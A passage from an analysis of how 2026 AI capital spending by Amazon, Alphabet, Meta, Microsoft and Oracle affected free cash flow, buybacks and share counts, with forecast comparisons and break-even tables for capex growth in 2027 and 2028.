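| Alphabet's free cash flow, 2026 | 10 to 20 | −9 to −19 |
| Meta's free cash flow, 2026 | −5 to 15 | −9 to 6 |
| Microsoft's free cash flow, year to June 2026 | 66 | 67 (final) |

Analysts correctly warned that free cash flow would fall, but they underestimated how much, mainly because the companies raised capex during the year. Operating cash flow is close to what analysts expected at Amazon, somewhat lower at Alphabet and somewhat higher at Meta.

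Forecasts for the companies combined missed by more. Analysts expected the largest technology companies' total free cash flow to fall 64% in 2026, according to *Big Tech reining in stake buybacks to fund AI race* (Wittenstein, 2026). If they started from CNBC's figure of $200 billion for 2025, that would leave $72 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are instead heading for a combined result between a $12 billion deficit and a $13 billion surplus. Goldman Sachs analysts had expected hyperscaler capex to equal 92% of operating cash flow, but it reached 103% for the five companies in the first nine months. In September, a London research firm still expected capex to take nearly all of the year's operating cash flow, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026).

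Goldman's analysts also expected capex growth to start slowing in the second half of 2026, but it has not slowed yet. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second. Their plans imply growth of about 60% to 80% in the fourth quarter, so Goldman may still be right by a small margin.

Some later forecasts look too gloomy. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) projects a shortfall of that size for the full year. If its five firms are the same as Reuters', they would need a combined deficit of $79 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that figure. If the companies follow their own plans and Oracle's deficit continues at the pace S&P expects, they would end the year $18 billion to $43 billion short. Even if Amazon spent as much in the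 fourth quarter as in the third, the shortfall would be no more than about $71 billion.

The five companies' combined free cash flow was negative over nine months but positive over twelve, so whether Evercore's "red flag" now applies depends on the period used. If the companies follow their plans, the full-year figure will resolve the question.

### Does the shortfall matter?

Optimists point first to demand. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had $2.5 trillion of signed cloud business still to deliver, $160 billion more than a quarter earlier, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流* (2026). The research notes it summarizes describe the cash shortage as temporary, caused by a concentrated burst of investment. They forecast that more of the new capacity will enter service in 2027 and 2028, raising cloud revenue and operating cash flow while capex growth slows naturally.

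Cloud revenue growth supports the first half of this argument. In the latest quarter, revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Azure and 39% at AWS. But the notes give no strong reason for capex to slow on its own. If demand stays as high as expected, the companies will have good reason to keep building, and they say they will.

The $2.5 trillion also depends on a few customers. OpenAI accounts for at least $218 billion of Microsoft's backlog and about half of Oracle's $664 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion at Amazon. If Amazon's backlog includes all of that, the two AI developers account for at least a quarter of the $2.5 trillion, before counting the $280 billion Anthropic has promised to other suppliers. The cloud companies' backlogs can therefore shrink together. If OpenAI could not raise the money to meet its commitments, Microsoft and Oracle would both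 lose revenue, and the data centers they had built for it would come onto the market at the same time.

Another defense is that most investors don't focus on free cash flow (FCF). Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, wrote that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF". The evidence from share prices is mixed. Amazon's shares rose in July when it reported its first negative trailing free cash flow of the year, while Alphabet's fell that month despite a record profit. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) interpreted the fall in Meta's shares in October as a sign that investors were growing wary of data center spending, though Meta's newly disclosed commitments may have mattered more.

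Schilsky may well be right about investors, but earnings per share will not escape the cost of the buildout. Depreciation is still catching up. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last about six years, and the rest on data centers, according to Fitzgerald. Suppose the whole group divided its $556.9 billion of capex in the same way, and its buildings last 25 years on average:

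yearly depreciation = (65% × $556.9 billion ÷ 6) + (35% × $556.9 billion ÷ 25) = $68 billion

Nine months of spending would therefore add about $68 billion a year to costs once all of it was in use. That is more than three times Alphabet's depreciation charge for 2025. Depreciation on some older equipment will end in the meantime, but that equipment cost far less. The new equipment has to earn about $68 billion a year, after running costs, before it adds to profit.

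Without buybacks, earnings per share also grow more slowly, because profit is no longer divided among fewer shares each year. Analysts at ING, a Dutch bank, found that Alphabet reduced its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which added about 2% a year to earnings per share. If profit grows 10%, earnings per share grow 12.2% when the share count falls 2%, but only 7.8% when it rises 2%. Alphabet's share count rose 1.2% in the first half of 2026, before it had sold any shares through its at-the-market program.

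The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. An investor who watches only earnings per share will see the same spending later, as depreciation and a larger share count. By then the company will also know better what the equipment earns. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it will earn enough, and investors can't tell that from free cash flow.

The short life of AI chips makes the question more urgent. Chips with a six-year life lose a third of it if they stand idle for two years, whereas a company can wait decades for a data center to fill up. Free cash flow could recover strongly when growth stops, but the companies will still have to replace old chips, so capex is unlikely to return to its 2024 level.

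### What lost buybacks mean for the market

Banks have been less worried about the effect on the stock market as a whole. *Big Tech Buyback Retreat Signals AI Spending Era* (Scott, 2026) reports that Barclays thought the slowdown in technology companies' buybacks was unlikely to weigh much on other shares. An index of S&P 500 companies that buy back a lot of their stock had lagged the wider market by 30%, so heavy buybacks had evidently not been necessary for shares to do well. *AI Spending Surge Poses Little Threat To S&P 500 Buybacks* (Scott, 2026) reports that Deutsche Bank reached a similar conclusion in June, because record earnings were keeping buybacks on track at other companies.

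Global figures support the banks' view. Buybacks worldwide rose 26.8% to $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and technology companies overtook financial companies as the largest source, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026). Since Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares that quarter, other technology companies must have bought back heavily.

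In July, the American technology and communication sectors had a shareholder yield of only 0.28%, compared with 1.99% for the rest of the market, according to MSCI, which compiles stock indexes. Shareholder yield is the cash returned to shareholders as a percentage of market value. These sectors make up about 43.5% of US market value, so the yield for the whole market was about 1.25%. The 0.28% figure is hard to reconcile with record technology buybacks unless MSCI subtracts new share sales, in which case Alphabet's June offering would lower the sectors' yield considerably.

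Barclays and MSCI can both be right. The rest of the market still returns plenty of cash, so buybacks aren't collapsing across the board. But investors who own mainly these five companies now get very little cash back and, at Alphabet and Oracle, have to share future profits with new shareholders. Ehren Stanhope of the asset manager Franklin Templeton said that after 15 years of returning surplus capital to investors, companies may increasingly ask them for capital instead.

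### How fast capex can grow before the gap widens

The group's free cash flow is zero when operating cash flow equals capex. Starting from the totals for the first nine months of 2026, the most capex can grow in the same months of 2027 without leaving a deficit is:

break-even capex growth = (1 + growth in operating cash flow) × 542.9 ÷ 556.9 − 1

If operating cash flow grows 29% again, it would reach about $700 billion. Capex could then grow about 26% (1.29 × 0.975 − 1) to match it, and any capex above $700 billion would leave the group in deficit.

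At that point the companies would still have no cash left for shareholders. The table also shows the growth rates needed to cover dividends at their 2026 level, and the rates needed to restore buybacks to their 2025 level as well.

| Growth in operating cash flow | Capex growth that leaves zero free cash flow | That also covers dividends | That also restores 2025 buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 10% | −4% |
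| 29% | 26% | 19% | 4% |
| 40% | 36% | 30% | 15% |

With another year of 29% growth, the companies could increase capex by at most 4% and still return as much cash as they did in 2025 without raising money. Large buybacks across the group are therefore very unlikely in 2027.

The group figure also relies on Microsoft's surplus, which the other four companies can't use. Those four had combined operating cash flow of about $383 billion and capex of about $451 billion. If their operating cash flow grows 29%, they will avoid a combined deficit only if their capex grows less than 10%.

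Another 29% is a demanding assumption because it means adding $157 billion in nine months, after about $122 billion in 2026. Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40%, and much of the capacity now under construction will start bringing in revenue. But Alphabet's operating cash flow grew only 13% in the first nine months of 2026, and Meta's growth slowed to 9% in the third quarter. Oracle would need to receive even larger prepayments in 2027, or the group's growth would slow. Rent and interest will also take more cash as leases begin and debt grows.

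The companies have not given totals for 2027, but nothing they have said suggests growth below 26%. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Atkins reports that Microsoft told investors its spending would accelerate. Meta already has $121.4 billion of contract payments due in 2027. Oracle plans at least $90 billion of capex for the year to May, up from $55.7 billion.

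Fitzgerald's estimate of $1 trillion for the four largest companies would mean capex growth of 37%. If all five companies increased capex at that rate, they would have a deficit of about $63 billion in the first nine months of 2027, even if operating cash flow grew 29%. To break even, they would need operating cash flow to grow about 40%. S&P's forecast of more than $1.3 trillion, which includes SpaceX, implies capex growth of roughly 45% to 60%, which would leave the five $110 billion to $190 billion short over the same nine months.

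Even if the deficit widens in 2027, one year of slower capex growth could return the group to surplus in 2028. If capex grows 37% in 2027 and operating cash flow grows 29% in both 2027 and 2028, capex growth would have to fall below 18% in 2028 to produce a surplus. If operating cash flow grew only 20% a year, capex could rise no more than 2% in 2028. S&P expects no recovery until 2029, so it probably expects cash flow to grow more slowly than 29%, heavy capex to last longer, or both.
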